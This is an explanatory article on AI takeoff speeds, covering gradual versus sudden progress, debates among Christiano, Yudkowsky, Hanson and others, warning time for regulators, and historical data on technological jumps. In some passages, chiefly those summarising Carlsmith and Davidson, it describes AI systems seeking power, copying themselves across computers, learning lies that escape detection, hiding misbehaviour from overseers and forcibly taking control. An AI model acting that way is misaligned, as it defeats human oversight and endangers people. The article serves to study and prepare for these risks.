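# Gradual and Sudden AI Progress: How the Shape of the Advance Affects What the World Notices and Does

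## What gradual and sudden AI progress mean

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems have grown more capable year after year, and many researchers expect them to match and then surpass people at nearly all intellectual work. They disagree about whether this will happen through a long series of modest improvements or mostly at once, through a single discovery. Researchers call the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it "takeoff", and they have argued about its shape, on and off, since the 1960s. The argument matters outside the field because people often claim that gradual progress lets governments and the public see where AI is heading and respond in time, while a sudden breakthrough does not.

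Two hypothetical scenarios show the difference between gradual and sudden progress. Both begin with AI that can do about a fifth of desk work and end three years later with AI that can do all of it. In the first, developers release a slightly better model every month. Bookkeepers notice first, then programmers, then managers, and anyone who plots the test scores can extend the trend. In the second, the systems hardly improve for thirty-five months. Then a small team changes how it trains its models, and the next one can do all desk work. Both worlds end up with equally capable AI, but only the first has had three years of practice with increasingly capable models.

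Progress is gradual, or continuous, when gains stay close to the earlier trend, even if that trend is steep. A sudden breakthrough, or discontinuity, is a single step equal to years of progress on that trend. Tom Davidson, who studied the question for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, asked in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff* whether human-level AI will be "a bolt from the blue" or whether AI nearly as capable will exist many years earlier.

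### When, how fast and how smoothly

Smoothness is easy to confuse with the date advanced AI arrives, which people in the field call "timelines", or with the speed at which it improves afterward. Answering one of these three questions does not answer the other two.

Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts AI development, suspects in an essay for the blog Planned Obsolescence that many people who worry little about catastrophe now expect artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do virtually all the cognitive work people do) very soon, but expect it to transform the physical world very late. To measure the gap, Cotra supposes that AI automates all the intellectual work of scientists and engineers in 2028, and asks how many years of progress, at the old human pace, physical technologies such as batteries, materials and spacecraft would then make in each calendar year. On the classic "fast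 takeoff" view, AI improves itself for some months and then produces centuries' worth of technology within months, weeks or days. On the view that people call "slow", an unrecognisable world is still only years away, while many sceptics expect no takeoff at all.

Progress can also be both fast and smooth. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith defines a fast takeoff as one that goes very rapidly from a lower level of capability to a much higher and riskier one, and a discontinuous takeoff as one that goes much faster than an extrapolation from history would have predicted. If the historical trend is already steep, AI can follow it exactly and still become much more capable in a short time. For example, if the length of the tasks that AI can complete keeps doubling every four months, it will double nine times in three years. AI that could complete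 one-hour tasks at the start would then be able to complete tasks of about five hundred hours, or three months of full-time work.

Progress can be continuous and still very fast. The blogger Scott Alexander compared it to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous, since every point on it is only slightly above or below the points a millimetre away, but which you still would not want to ski down. He had in mind Davidson's model of takeoff, in which AI helps with AI research. In the model's central scenario, AI goes from being able to do 20% of jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them in about three years, and becomes significantly superhuman within another year, without any sudden jumps. A sudden jump, on the other hand, may not take AI very far. A discovery could deliver five years of expected progress in a week and leave AI well short of human ability, with progress then returning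 to its old pace.

Carlsmith separates the speed of takeoff from whether it is concentrated, with one actor having far more powerful AI than anyone else, and from whether it runs on feedback loops in which AI speeds up its own development. A takeoff can be fast even if several developers keep pace with one another and humans do the research.

### Three curves that need not match

Progress may also look gradual or sudden depending on whether one measures what the best system inside a laboratory can do, what the public can use, or how AI affects the economy. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) make nearly the same distinction in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study for the research organisation RAND. They separate when a capability first exists, probably within the company that built it, from when it is deployed in widely used products and when it begins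 to measurably affect such things as productivity, labour markets or national security. They point out that a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right, because they are forecasting different events.

AI progress can look different to the public than it does inside the laboratory because developers choose when to release their systems. If a company improves its system every week but publishes a new version twice a year, the public sees steady progress as a series of jumps. If it holds its models back for two years, the public sees one large jump, even though people inside the company saw no sudden change. Conversely, a company that makes a sudden discovery might release it in weakened versions, or at a price that few can pay at first, so that the public sees something close to a gradual advance.

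Economic effects usually lag further behind. Sarma and colleagues cite research on the electrification of American factories, where productivity gains across the sector came two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity. They doubt that AI's effects will take as long. Companies distribute software over the internet almost instantly, ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its launch, and a sufficiently capable AI might help organise its own deployment.

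Davidson's longer *Takeoff speeds report* distinguishes "capabilities takeoff", the improvement of AI itself, from "impact takeoff", the growth of its effects on the world. Either can outpace the other. If regulation and safety concerns keep advanced AI out of the economy at first and ease only over decades, a fast capabilities takeoff produces a slow impact takeoff. If firms adopt each generation of AI more quickly than the last, the effects accelerate faster than the technology. In Davidson's extreme case, rules hold AI's economic impact near zero until a misaligned system, one pursuing goals its makers did not intend, forcibly takes control. Economic data would give little warning of such a takeover.

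Cotra's fast-takeoff scenario has the same structure. AI's cognitive abilities would improve rapidly but smoothly from 2026 through 2029, while physical technology would barely change for much of that time and then advance sharply. The takeoff would be gradual for employees of an AI company and sudden for everyone else. In *Brief Notes on Hard Takeoff, Value Alignment, and Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2017), Gopal Sarma insists on an older convention, in which the speed of takeoff means the rate of change of intelligence in the AI systems, not the changes that people perceive around them. That definition suits a theory of machine intelligence but is less useful to a legislature, which can react only to the changes that reach it.

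### From an intelligence explosion to doublings of output

The idea of a runaway takeoff goes back to a 1965 paper by the statistician I. J. Good, which the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky quotes at the start of *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). Good imagined a machine that could far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human. Since designing machines is one of those activities, this machine could design a better one, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. His argument gives a reason for progress to accelerate, but it does not establish how long the explosion would last or how far ahead of the older trend it would be at the start.

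Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson argued about those gaps in a long series of blog posts in late 2008, now collected in a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. "Foom" was their word for an AI that improves its own capabilities very quickly. Yudkowsky thought this likely, while Hanson expected something more like the Industrial Revolution, with improvement spread over many firms and inventions. In a passage reproduced on the wiki page *Comparison of AI takeoff scenarios*, Hanson accepts that an economy based on AI would grow faster than today's, and says that they disagree about how fast one AI system would grow relative to the rest. Much of the founding debate about "fast" takeoff was therefore about how concentrated the growth would be.

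The philosopher Nick Bostrom classified takeoffs by how long they last in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. As the research group AI Impacts summarises his definitions, a slow takeoff takes decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. These categories are of limited use without agreement on when a takeoff starts and ends, and AI Impacts notes that the criteria for one having occurred are generally ambiguous. A takeoff's duration also doesn't show whether it broke with the trend before it.

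The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed a test that avoids both difficulties. *Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018) defines takeoff as slow if world output, the total value of what the world produces, doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. Likewise, an eight-year doubling should come before a two-year one. The test requires only economic statistics, so nobody has to decide what counts as human-level intelligence. The relevant measure is the ratio between one doubling time and the next.

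In the figures Davidson compiled, the doubling time of world output fell from 223 years in 1820 to 83 years in 1870 and 33 years in 1913. Each of the four doublings between 1100 and 1913 came two to three times as fast as the one before, and the ratio has stayed below two since then. The record plausibly contains a ratio above four only around the invention of agriculture. Davidson counts ratios of four or more as fast takeoff and ratios of two or less as slow, so the threshold for "fast" is just above any ratio in the past nine centuries. Davidson's best guess for AI is a couple of ratios of three or four, with a better than 20% chance of one above eight.

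So Christiano's "slow" is chiefly a statement about continuity, and the years involved are few. On Bostrom's scale such a takeoff could easily count as moderate. Nor would it necessarily feel slow. *A slow takeoff might still look fast*, a post on the forum LessWrong, supposes that AI is a perfect substitute for human labour, so that total output is simply AI output plus human output, and that AI output triples every year. Setting human output at 1 and holding it constant gives these figures:

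| Year | AI output | Total output | Growth over the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 1.01 | |
| 1 | 0.04 | 1.04 | 2% |
| 2 | 0.11 | 1.11 | 7% |
| 3 | 0.33 | 1.33 | 20% |
| 4 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 50% |
| 5 | 3.00 | 4.00 | 100% |

Between year 0 and year 4 total output falls just short of doubling, and a little ordinary growth in human output makes up the difference. The economy then doubles in year 5 alone, so the takeoff counts as slow. Yet at the end of year 2 AI produces only about a ninth of what people do, which makes it a large new industry but not the end of the old economy. Three years later it produces three times as much as people do.

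### Why a "slow" takeoff means larger effects sooner

Christiano's "slow" takeoff is one in which AI starts to matter sooner. He and believers in fast takeoff disagree mostly about the world before powerful AI exists. He argues that a somewhat worse version of a technology is easier to build than the finished one, and that a somewhat worse AGI would have almost as big an impact, so somebody will build it first and it will change a great deal. Believers in fast takeoff think weaker systems will be much less useful, and expect powerful AI to arrive in a world rather like that of 2018. Suppose both sides agree that superintelligence, AI far beyond the best human experts at virtually everything, will arrive in 2040. On the fast view, 2039 could be a fairly ordinary year, whereas on Christiano's, world output will already have doubled over the previous four years or so, and governments and armies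 will have had to reorganise themselves around AI that is not yet superintelligent.

In a 2021 discussion of Christiano's essay, Yudkowsky called this framing disingenuous. He argued that the two sides can't agree on a fixed date when superintelligence comes within reach, because that date depends on what one believes about how intelligence scales. Measured from the present, he said, people who expect a slow takeoff usually expect AI's large effects later than people who expect a fast one. In his view, the correct graph shows the slow curve starting a little before the fast one peaks, then rising gradually and reaching the heights later.

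The two graphs hold different things constant. Christiano is right that, whatever the date of superintelligence, gradual progress puts more of AI's effects before it. Claiming that gradual progress also makes things happen at an earlier date requires another premise, and Davidson supplies one. If AGI takes a given amount of computing and research to build, a gradual takeoff brings it forward, because the weaker systems along the way do more to speed up the work. Someone who expects gradual progress because they think AGI is harder to build than others suppose cannot use that argument, and Yudkowsky's graph is the right one for them.

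The vocabulary has also caused confusion. Raemon, a LessWrong writer who long understood "slow takeoff" to mean one that lasts longer, complains in *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* that policymakers will predictably take the term to mean long timelines. Raemon would prefer "smooth" and "sharp". An official who assumes that smooth progress is far off may delay preparations for which only a few years remain.

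### Whether economic output registers AI in time

Christiano's test tracks growth in output, but what matters for safety is the point of no return, when people lose most of their power to steer events. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo has pressed this objection hardest. Output grows faster only after AI has acquired certain abilities and firms have put them to use. The point of no return also follows certain AI abilities after some delay, but the abilities and the delay may be different, and Kokotajlo sees no reason to expect it to coincide with the faster growth.

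Several of Kokotajlo's examples depend on cost and time. To speed up the whole economy, AI has to be cheaper than the workers it replaces, and somebody has to design new products, test them and build the factories. A political faction that wants one brilliant AI strategist could pay a million dollars a day for it, years before AI is cheap enough to affect ordinary jobs. Rival powers might also keep their best systems off the market, so that economic output stays flat while AI improves.

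Kokotajlo uses European conquest as a historical parallel. By 1700 European powers directly ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, while gross world product still seemed to be on its ancient trend. Its growth picked up substantially only around 1850. This evidence is weaker than it looks, as Kokotajlo conceded after a critic replied that the acceleration had begun much earlier in the conquering countries. Britain's population grew by about 0.39% a year between 1500 and 1700, compared with roughly 0.08% for the world in the two thousand years before AD 1000. But that reply makes output a useful signal only for an observer who knew which country to watch, and it doesn't affect the argument about cost and delay.

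Davidson largely accepts the objection, describing economic measures as lagging indicators that may not show signs of AI's abilities until long after dangerous capabilities exist. Output can also understate those abilities because production needs physical inputs as well as thinking, such as the bricks in a house. In Davidson's growth model, even an unlimited supply of cognitive labour would raise output only about fourfold until technology improved or people built more machines and factories. Davidson therefore relies mainly on a measure of capability: the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by what people earned for doing them in 2020, and AI that could automate all of them. This measure would reflect AI's abilities earlier than output does, but Davidson acknowledges that there is no straightforward way to take it.

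## The case that gradual progress gives the world time to respond

People who prefer gradual progress hope that some measure of AI's abilities will rise steadily enough for governments to see danger coming and act before it arrives. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* quotes a 2020 version of this argument by the researcher Ben Garfinkel. He reasoned that if progress is gradual and AI tends to develop dangerous goals, people should notice well before the problem becomes catastrophic. They would then presumably stop building systems that keep failing in the same alarming way, and they would have plenty of time to work on solutions.

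This argument makes five claims, any of which could be false even if the other four are true: (1) weaker AI comes before dangerous AI, (2) people use the weaker AI, (3) using it shows them what it can do and where it goes wrong, (4) its improvement forms a trend that they can project forward, and (5) institutions act on that projection while mistakes are still tolerable.

### What each step assumes

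Weaker systems should come first because, as Christiano argued, they are easier to build. Google DeepMind also assumes rough continuity in its safety planning. But the argument holds only if the dangerous abilities themselves improve gradually. A developer's models could improve steadily at writing and arithmetic, and the latest one could still abruptly become good at designing viruses.

The public learns little from a system that stays in the laboratory, which is one reason OpenAI gives for releasing models often, a policy it calls iterative deployment. The argument assumes that other developers do the same, that customers can afford the models and that the law lets people use them. It also assumes enough time between models. In the gradual view that Sarma and colleagues describe, developers deploy each improvement and people observe its effects before the next major advance. But if a new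 model comes out every three months and hospitals need a year to find out what a model does for their patients, their evidence will always be four generations out of date.

People find faults only if they look for them. *How do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the example of a calculator. The post's author never checks its sums by hand, because the calculator is much less likely to be wrong, and so would miss an occasional, subtly wrong answer. Users may come to treat AI the same way as it improves. The lessons from weak systems also carry over only if those systems resemble strong ones closely enough. Engineers who have studied AI with twice human ability may have learned little about the dangers of AI far beyond that.

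The same post concludes that engineers who move in small steps are still more likely to catch a problem in time. But gradual progress reduces the total risk only if engineers learn enough between steps to make later steps safer than earlier ones. Without that learning, ten steps that each carry a 2% risk of disaster carry a combined risk of about 18%, which is no better than a single leap with the same risk.

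To project a trend forward, people need a measure that rises with dangerous abilities and some idea of the level at which danger begins. A leading candidate is the length of the tasks that AI agents (systems that carry out work on their own) can complete in half of their attempts, measured by the time a skilled person would need. Sarma and colleagues report that the evaluation organisation METR found this length doubling about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. However, the tasks are mostly software work, and nobody knows what task length corresponds to an ability to disable a power grid or escape human control. Extrapolation also assumes that progress is continuous, so people can't use it to predict a breakthrough.

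Finally, the argument needs officials who have the authority to act, want to use it, and can finish in time. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*, a post that reconstructs the reasoning behind OpenAI's strategy without fully endorsing it, observes that regulation often comes in response to problems. Once a problem appears, governments need time to draft, approve and implement each measure. That approach works as long as the early mistakes are small. If a model of middling ability can help someone start a pandemic, mistakes could be catastrophic long before superintelligence.

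### Learning from smaller failures

Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* gives the most careful account of how this learning might work. It uses "correction" to mean noticing that an AI system is trying to gain or keep power in ways nobody intended, and preventing it. Correction can be easy, as when a laboratory sees that a system has tried to open a Bitcoin wallet and shuts it down, or very hard, as when a system has copied itself onto an unknown number of computers around the world. Weak systems are easier to correct. They are also more likely to misbehave where someone will catch them, because they are worse at predicting when they will be caught. Carlsmith therefore expects "warning shots", early misbehaviour in fairly weak systems, and would rather they came sooner, when they are easier to contain and leave the world more time to work out what they mean.

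People may respond to an incident by changing much more than the system that caused it. Companies recall products, legislatures pass laws, and governments reach agreements that would have been out of the question a year earlier. Carlsmith points out that countries such as the United States cut back nuclear power after high-profile accidents, plausibly more than was good for them, and that societies have avoided human cloning mainly for ethical reasons. If AI improves gradually, such responses accumulate. The first very powerful systems then enter a world that has spent years building defences against earlier systems, so a forecast based on how today's institutions would handle future AI is too pessimistic.

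A sudden breakthrough removes most of these benefits. Carlsmith writes about rapid escalation in general, of which a breakthrough to dangerous capability is the extreme case. The world has less time to learn from failures and put remedies in place, and must do so amid much greater upheaval. The leading developer also gains a larger advantage over its rivals. A three-month lead means a slightly better product when progress is slow, but a vastly more capable one when those months contain several years' worth of progress. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff* describes a plan to use each generation of AI to help make the next one safe, for example GPT-5 to align GPT-6. A sudden jump undermines this plan, because the larger the gap between two models, the less the older one can do to check the newer one.

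People sometimes express the worry by saying that humanity must succeed on the "first critical try", with no chance to learn from failure. Carlsmith's later essay, *On first critical tries in AI alignment*, replies that people do sometimes get complicated things right the first time, as with the moon landing, which followed work on similar problems where less was at stake. Gradual progress allows more of this kind of practice. But it is uncertain how closely practice can resemble the real case, since an AI system that has no chance of taking over may behave differently from one that does.

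Carlsmith thinks it is overoptimistic to rely on warning shots, even if progress is gradual. People can recognise a problem without solving it, or fix the wrong thing. For example, a developer that penalises a model for lying may train it to tell only lies that nobody can detect. Some developers may carry on despite the warning because they think the risk is lower than others do or because they want the profit. Carlsmith draws a discouraging comparison with climate change. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896, the issue reached the highest levels of government in the late 1960s, and a scientific consensus began to form in the 1980s, yet the problem has kept growing. AI could be different because its harms may be more immediate and easier to attribute.

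Carlsmith's most troubling point is that warning incidents may become rarer whether or not anyone has fixed the underlying fault, because a more capable system can better predict which behaviour people will catch. A regulator who saw fewer incidents each year would conclude that the safety measures were working. AI systems might also seek power openly for only a short time, even if their general abilities grow slowly, because a system that understands enough to see power as useful is close to understanding enough to avoid getting caught.

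### How much warning is enough

Gradual progress helps if warning time is longer than response time. Warning time runs from the evidence that would justify acting to the arrival of the capability that makes action urgent. Response time runs from the same evidence to the date a measure takes effect.

An illustration with invented numbers shows how sensitive the result is. Suppose a measure of capability doubles every T months, officials take alarm when it reaches level W, and danger begins at level D. The measure has to double log₂(D/W) times to get from one level to the other, so:

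**Warning time = T × log₂(D/W)**

Let the measure be the length of task that AI can complete. Officials take alarm at 8 hours, a working day, and danger begins at 128 hours, a little over three weeks of full-time work. That is a sixteenfold increase, or four doublings. If each takes six months, officials have 24 months, and a law that takes 18 months comes into force with six to spare. Other paths between the same levels give different answers:

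| Path | Warning time | Result for an 18-month law |
|---|---|---|
| Steady doubling every 6 months | 24 months | 6 months early |
| Steady doubling every 4 months | 16 months | 2 months late |
| First doubling takes 6 months, each later one 20% less than the last | 17.7 months | about 9 days late |
| Fourfold jump from 8 to 32, then steady doubling every 6 months | 12 months | 6 months late |
| Sixteenfold jump from 8 to 128 | none | 18 months late |
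| Sixteenfold jump from 1 to 16, then steady doubling every 6 months | 18 months | just in time |

The law comes too late on two of the smooth paths. On the accelerating one, the four doublings take 6, 4.8, 3.84 and 3.07 months, so the law is slightly late even though progress never jumps. Its drafters would have had little warning. If every doubling before the alarm had taken six months, they would have confirmed the faster pace only when the second doubling finished, 10.8 months after the alarm. They would then have had less than seven months left before the fourth doubling finished.

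The table also shows that the harm done by a jump depends on where it starts. A sixteenfold jump that starts well below the alarm level can leave enough time for the law, while a fourfold jump that starts at the alarm level does not. A jump among weak systems might even help by alarming people early.

Officials usually can't change T, but they can lower W. Taking alarm at 4 hours instead of 8 would add another six months on the steady path. Sarma and colleagues recommend choosing concrete triggers in advance, such as AI completing multiweek software projects on its own or automating more than half of AI research. Officials who commit to a trigger are less likely to raise their threshold for alarm each time they get used to a new model. But the trigger has to come early enough. One set at multiweek projects would be useless if danger began at three-week tasks.

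Infrequent measurement also shortens the warning. A government that reviews AI once a year could learn almost twelve months late that AI has reached the alarm level, which would nearly halve the 24 months in the example. Sarma and colleagues consider annual assessments too slow if transformative AI arrives in the late 2020s. But some responses take far less than 18 months. A company can recall a product in days, and a regulator that already has the power to order a recall may need little longer.

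### What a sudden breakthrough would be like

Scenarios of sudden progress usually involve a missing idea. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2*, which finds the scenario grossly implausible, quotes Bostrom's suggestion that if human-level AI has to wait for one key insight, the system that finally incorporates it might leap from below human ability to far above it. In the illustration, AI that has been stuck at 8-hour tasks for a year can suddenly complete 128-hour ones because a small team has changed its training method.

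The team would know first, probably from test results that looked too good to be true, and it might spend days or weeks looking for a mistake. Executives and security staff would hear next. The government would find out if the company or an employee told it, or if an intelligence service was already watching. Developers tend to use new systems internally first. Chan, Winter and colleagues warn in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) that developers could automate much of their research this way without anyone outside seeing it.

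Outsiders would have very little to go on. Before the breakthrough, a careful analyst with all the public data would reasonably have predicted another uneventful year. Afterwards, the analyst would have rumours, perhaps some leaked scores, and a demonstration under conditions the company chose. A true report of a sudden leap would sound much like the exaggerated reports that preceded it. To check it, a regulator would need access to the model and staff who could design tests for a kind of system that nobody outside the company had used.

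Meanwhile a handful of people would have to decide whether to keep the system running, what to connect it to, whom to tell, whether to have it design its own successor and whether to release it. *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* (Shaw, Herzog and Potter, 2026) argues that leading AI laboratories can already alter global security faster than states can design regulations. *How do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes* calls a fast takeoff by one small project a gamble on that team's ability to prevent disaster. It is also a gamble on the team's intentions. Chan and colleagues point out that the checks within and between governments and companies work only while nobody can vastly out-think and out-execute everyone else. They add that people with secret access to such a system could use it to persuade key decision-makers.

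The people in charge of a sudden breakthrough would also have to decide quickly. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) imagines the past century running at ten times its speed. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, wrote that a decision made within twenty-four hours would have been quite different and "filled with far more risks". Unlike the president's advisers, who understood what a nuclear missile was, the people responding to a sudden breakthrough would still be finding out what they had built.

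A sudden breakthrough does have some advantages. Before the first nuclear test, physicists calculated whether the explosion could ignite the atmosphere, and others later examined whether experiments at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, could cause a catastrophe. Each project had one obvious threshold, so critics knew when to ask for an assessment and whom to ask. With gradual progress, researchers may take each small step without assessing the whole. *Brief Notes on Hard Takeoff, Value Alignment, and Coherent Extrapolated Volition* argues that, if the first systems are correctly designed, a takeoff lasting days would disrupt the world less than one lasting years, because more intelligent systems would act with greater care and insight. But the designers would have to get everything right beforehand, without first practicing on weaker systems.

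The discovery also wouldn't reach everyone at once. Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, recommends making the most of "adaptation buffers", the periods between when a capability is first demonstrated and when it becomes widely accessible. After a sudden breakthrough, a government could use this period to prepare for criminals or terrorists getting hold of similar models. But it would have to know about the breakthrough, and the buffer gives no protection against the discoverer or the system itself. Only measures that already exist would help against those dangers, so Chan and colleagues want governments to prepare their responses in advance and activate them as evidence comes in.

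### How fast institutions can absorb change

Extra time helps only if institutions can use it to adapt. One objection to the case for gradual progress, raised after OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, is that an economy can adapt to new technology only at a limited rate. Degrees take three to six years, and people change jobs and governments change over five to ten years. On this view, society needed five to ten years to absorb the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, but GPT-4 became available about three months after ChatGPT did. People who made this objection wanted to limit growth in the computing used to train the largest models to 58% a year, or one doubling every 18 months. Under that limit, GPT-4 would have appeared in 2029.

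There is good evidence that some things can't be hurried. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* compares a tenfold acceleration of technology to a century in which it advances at the usual pace but people are awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Some official procedures take a minimum amount of time. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the US Food and Drug Administration held its key meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine almost a month after the trial results, possibly because it has to announce such meetings at least 15 days ahead. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that moving workers between industries may also cost more when the change is faster, as some economists think happened when Chinese imports surged. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) points out that AI could displace workers faster than they can retrain.

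The pace of progress that people can keep up with differs by field. Chan and colleagues note that AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture, distribute and administer every dose of a vaccine. In computer security, attackers and defenders could both work at the speed of AI. A pace that network administrators can handle might be far too fast for a health ministry.

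The objection is weaker where it assumes that society must adapt to each model before starting on the next. A company that adopts AI now can begin with the latest model, just as countries with few landlines went straight to mobile phones. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) defines adaptation as reducing the expected harm from a given capability at a given level of diffusion. Some protective measures of this kind last through many generations of AI. A hospital that can keep working without its computers has adapted to attacks by this year's models and probably by next year's. Laws go out of date faster, since a rule written for chatbots may not fit agents that act on their own.

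Supporters of gradual progress also reply that institutions respond faster with practice. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) urges governments and researchers to build the "expertise and muscle" for timely policy responses. Officials who have already regulated one generation of AI have definitions to reuse, staff who can test models and contacts at the companies. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff* likewise values a month during takeoff more than a month before it, because during takeoff safety researchers can experiment on powerful systems, legislators know what they are regulating, and ordinary people learn to use AI and to guard against it. The post therefore considers a longer takeoff worth an earlier start. One commenter objected that the speed of takeoff depends mostly on the technology, so companies can't simply choose a slow one.

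Practice has to start early to make much difference. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an institution responds to AI advances one at a time. Its first response takes 18 months, and each later one takes a third less time than the one before. The first advance arrives when AI reaches the alarm level, another follows every six months, and danger begins 24 months after the first. By then, an institution with no experience will have dealt with one of the four advances and be halfway through the second. An institution that had already responded twice before the alarm would need eight months for its next response and could deal with all four advances in about 20 months. This assumes that its experience still applies. AI may change the economy and politics so much that the earlier rules and agencies no longer fit, and the people who ran them may then be the most useful thing left from those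 earlier efforts.

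## Whether AI capabilities grow smoothly or in jumps

The case for gradual progress depends on weaker AI coming first and improving along a trend that people can project. Historical records provide some evidence of how often technologies depart from their trends, but interpreting them requires a way to measure the size of a jump.

### Measuring a jump

Researchers usually convert a jump into years. They work out how much a technology had been gaining each year, divide the new step by that yearly gain, and subtract the time that really passed:

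**Size of jump in years = (new value − last value) ÷ yearly gain − years since the last value**

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation*, a 2015 survey of past technologies that the group substantially revised in 2020, gives an example of a jump. Five years ago, a technology stood at 600 units and had been gaining two units a year. Then an invention takes it to 800. At the old rate, that 200-unit gain would have taken 100 years instead of five, so the invention came 95 years early.

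For a trend that grows by doubling, the same calculation uses doublings. A fourfold leap in the length of tasks that AI can complete is two doublings, which equals fourteen months of progress if each doubling normally takes seven months, or eight months if each takes four. Measuring a leap in time is useful because it shows how much warning people lose.

Whether an advance looks like a jump can depend heavily on which curve the analyst fits to the earlier data. The steamship Great Eastern was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in the size of the Royal Navy's largest warships. It was only 11 to 13 years ahead of a hyperbolic trend, which steepens faster.

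### Jumps in earlier technologies

Katja Grace, Daniel Kokotajlo and their colleagues at AI Impacts looked for inventions that might have broken a trend, chose measures with historical data, and calculated each jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. They recorded jumps of at least ten years and called those of at least a hundred "large". Because old data are often too patchy for reliable calculations, they also judged by eye whether each new point clearly left the earlier trend. They covered 38 trends in about 21 areas, from bridges to book production.

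| | Jumps of 10 years or more | Jumps of 100 years or more | 100 years or more and clearly off the trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of jumps | 88 | 39 | 14 |
| Events that caused them | 63 | 29 | 10 |
| Trends with at least one (of 38) | 20 | 15 | 12 |

Nearly a third of the trends contained a large, clear jump. This share overstates how common jumps are, because the researchers looked for them, and they describe their figures as a loose upper bound. Many of the trends also run for centuries, and on average a trend had about one large, clear jump per thousand years.

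The jumps were mostly in single features of a product, such as the size of a ship or the height of a building. Of 16 such trends, 13 had a jump of ten years or more, and 11 had one of a hundred or more. Six other trends came closer to measuring how well a product did its job, such as the amount of cotton one person could clean in a day. Two of those had a jump, and neither jump was large. Six is a small sample, but the pattern makes sense, because it is easier to greatly increase one feature, such as a tower's height, than to make the whole product much more useful.

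However, a jump in just one feature may be enough to make a technology dangerous. Nuclear weapons released so much more energy for their weight than earlier explosives that AI Impacts counts the jump as about 7,000 years of progress. The evidence on cost is weak, but they did not clearly provide more explosive power per dollar, so an economist who tracked only cost could have missed the jump.

The study covered two measures of AI, and neither showed a jump worth ten years of progress. The ratings of the best chess programs rose from 1984 to 2018 without one. AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition system that many people remember as a breakthrough, was not a jump of that size either, although the researchers had only two years of earlier results to compare it with. A ten-year cutoff is also too coarse for AI today. A jump worth two years of progress would count as smooth, yet it would use up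 all 24 months of warning in the earlier example of an 18-month law.

### Smooth relative to what

Google DeepMind bases much of its safety planning on the expectation that large jumps will be rare. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, assume that AI's general capabilities will rise fairly smoothly and predictably as developers add computing power, data and research effort. They do not assume that progress will also be smooth over calendar time, because AI may come to do much of the research itself.

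Suppose a certain gain in ability takes a thousand researcher-years of work. A company with a thousand researchers will need a year to achieve it. If the company adds AI that does the work of 11,000 more researchers, it will need a month. A chart of ability against research effort would show nothing unusual, but a chart of ability against time would show a year's progress in a month.

The assumption that capabilities grow roughly smoothly lets Shah and colleagues prepare for the abilities that could plausibly appear over the next few increases in scale and leave much more powerful systems for later. They can test their defences on today's models and find mistaken beliefs before much depends on them. If they can foresee roughly when models will become good at hacking, they can have better misuse detection running by then. They can still cope with sudden gains if these are rare, don't take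 a model from hopeless to reliable in one step, and stay within a narrow skill, so that the model's other weaknesses still limit what it can do.

Some people expect large jumps to be rare, partly because of how research works. When thousands of people work on a problem, they divide it into many parts. If the parts all depend on one another, a breakthrough in one leaves the others as bottlenecks. If the parts can replace one another, total progress is the sum of many contributions, and a lucky year in one area makes little difference.

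Shah and colleagues also draw on records of how models' scores rise with computing power. One analysis predicted scores on broad collections of tests after a tenfold increase in computing, with errors of up to 20 percentage points. Another predicted the average error rate over 17 tasks to within one point, using a twentieth of the computing that went into the final model. Scores on single tasks are harder to predict. Researchers call an ability "emergent" when small models lack it and large ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extending the small models' scores. Shah and colleagues found that most such jumps were no larger than 50 percentage points. They found only a few in which a model went from guessing to more than 90% correct, such as GPT-3 on a set of mathematical word problems. The two they describe followed increases in training computing of roughly tenfold or more.

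This is good evidence that broad averages rise smoothly with inputs, but that smoothness is more useful to a developer than to a government. Google DeepMind knows how much computing power and research effort it uses, and it expects AI to speed up its safety work along with everything else. A legislature does not pass laws faster because a company has automated its researchers. If automated research greatly speeds up progress, Shah and colleagues see a significant chance of a large jump in capabilities when measured against calendar time.

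### Many small improvements or one missing piece

Shah and colleagues accept that a radically different way of building AI could break the pattern. Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed mainly about how likely that is. In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, published on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander summarizes their dispute as a disagreement about how inventions happen.

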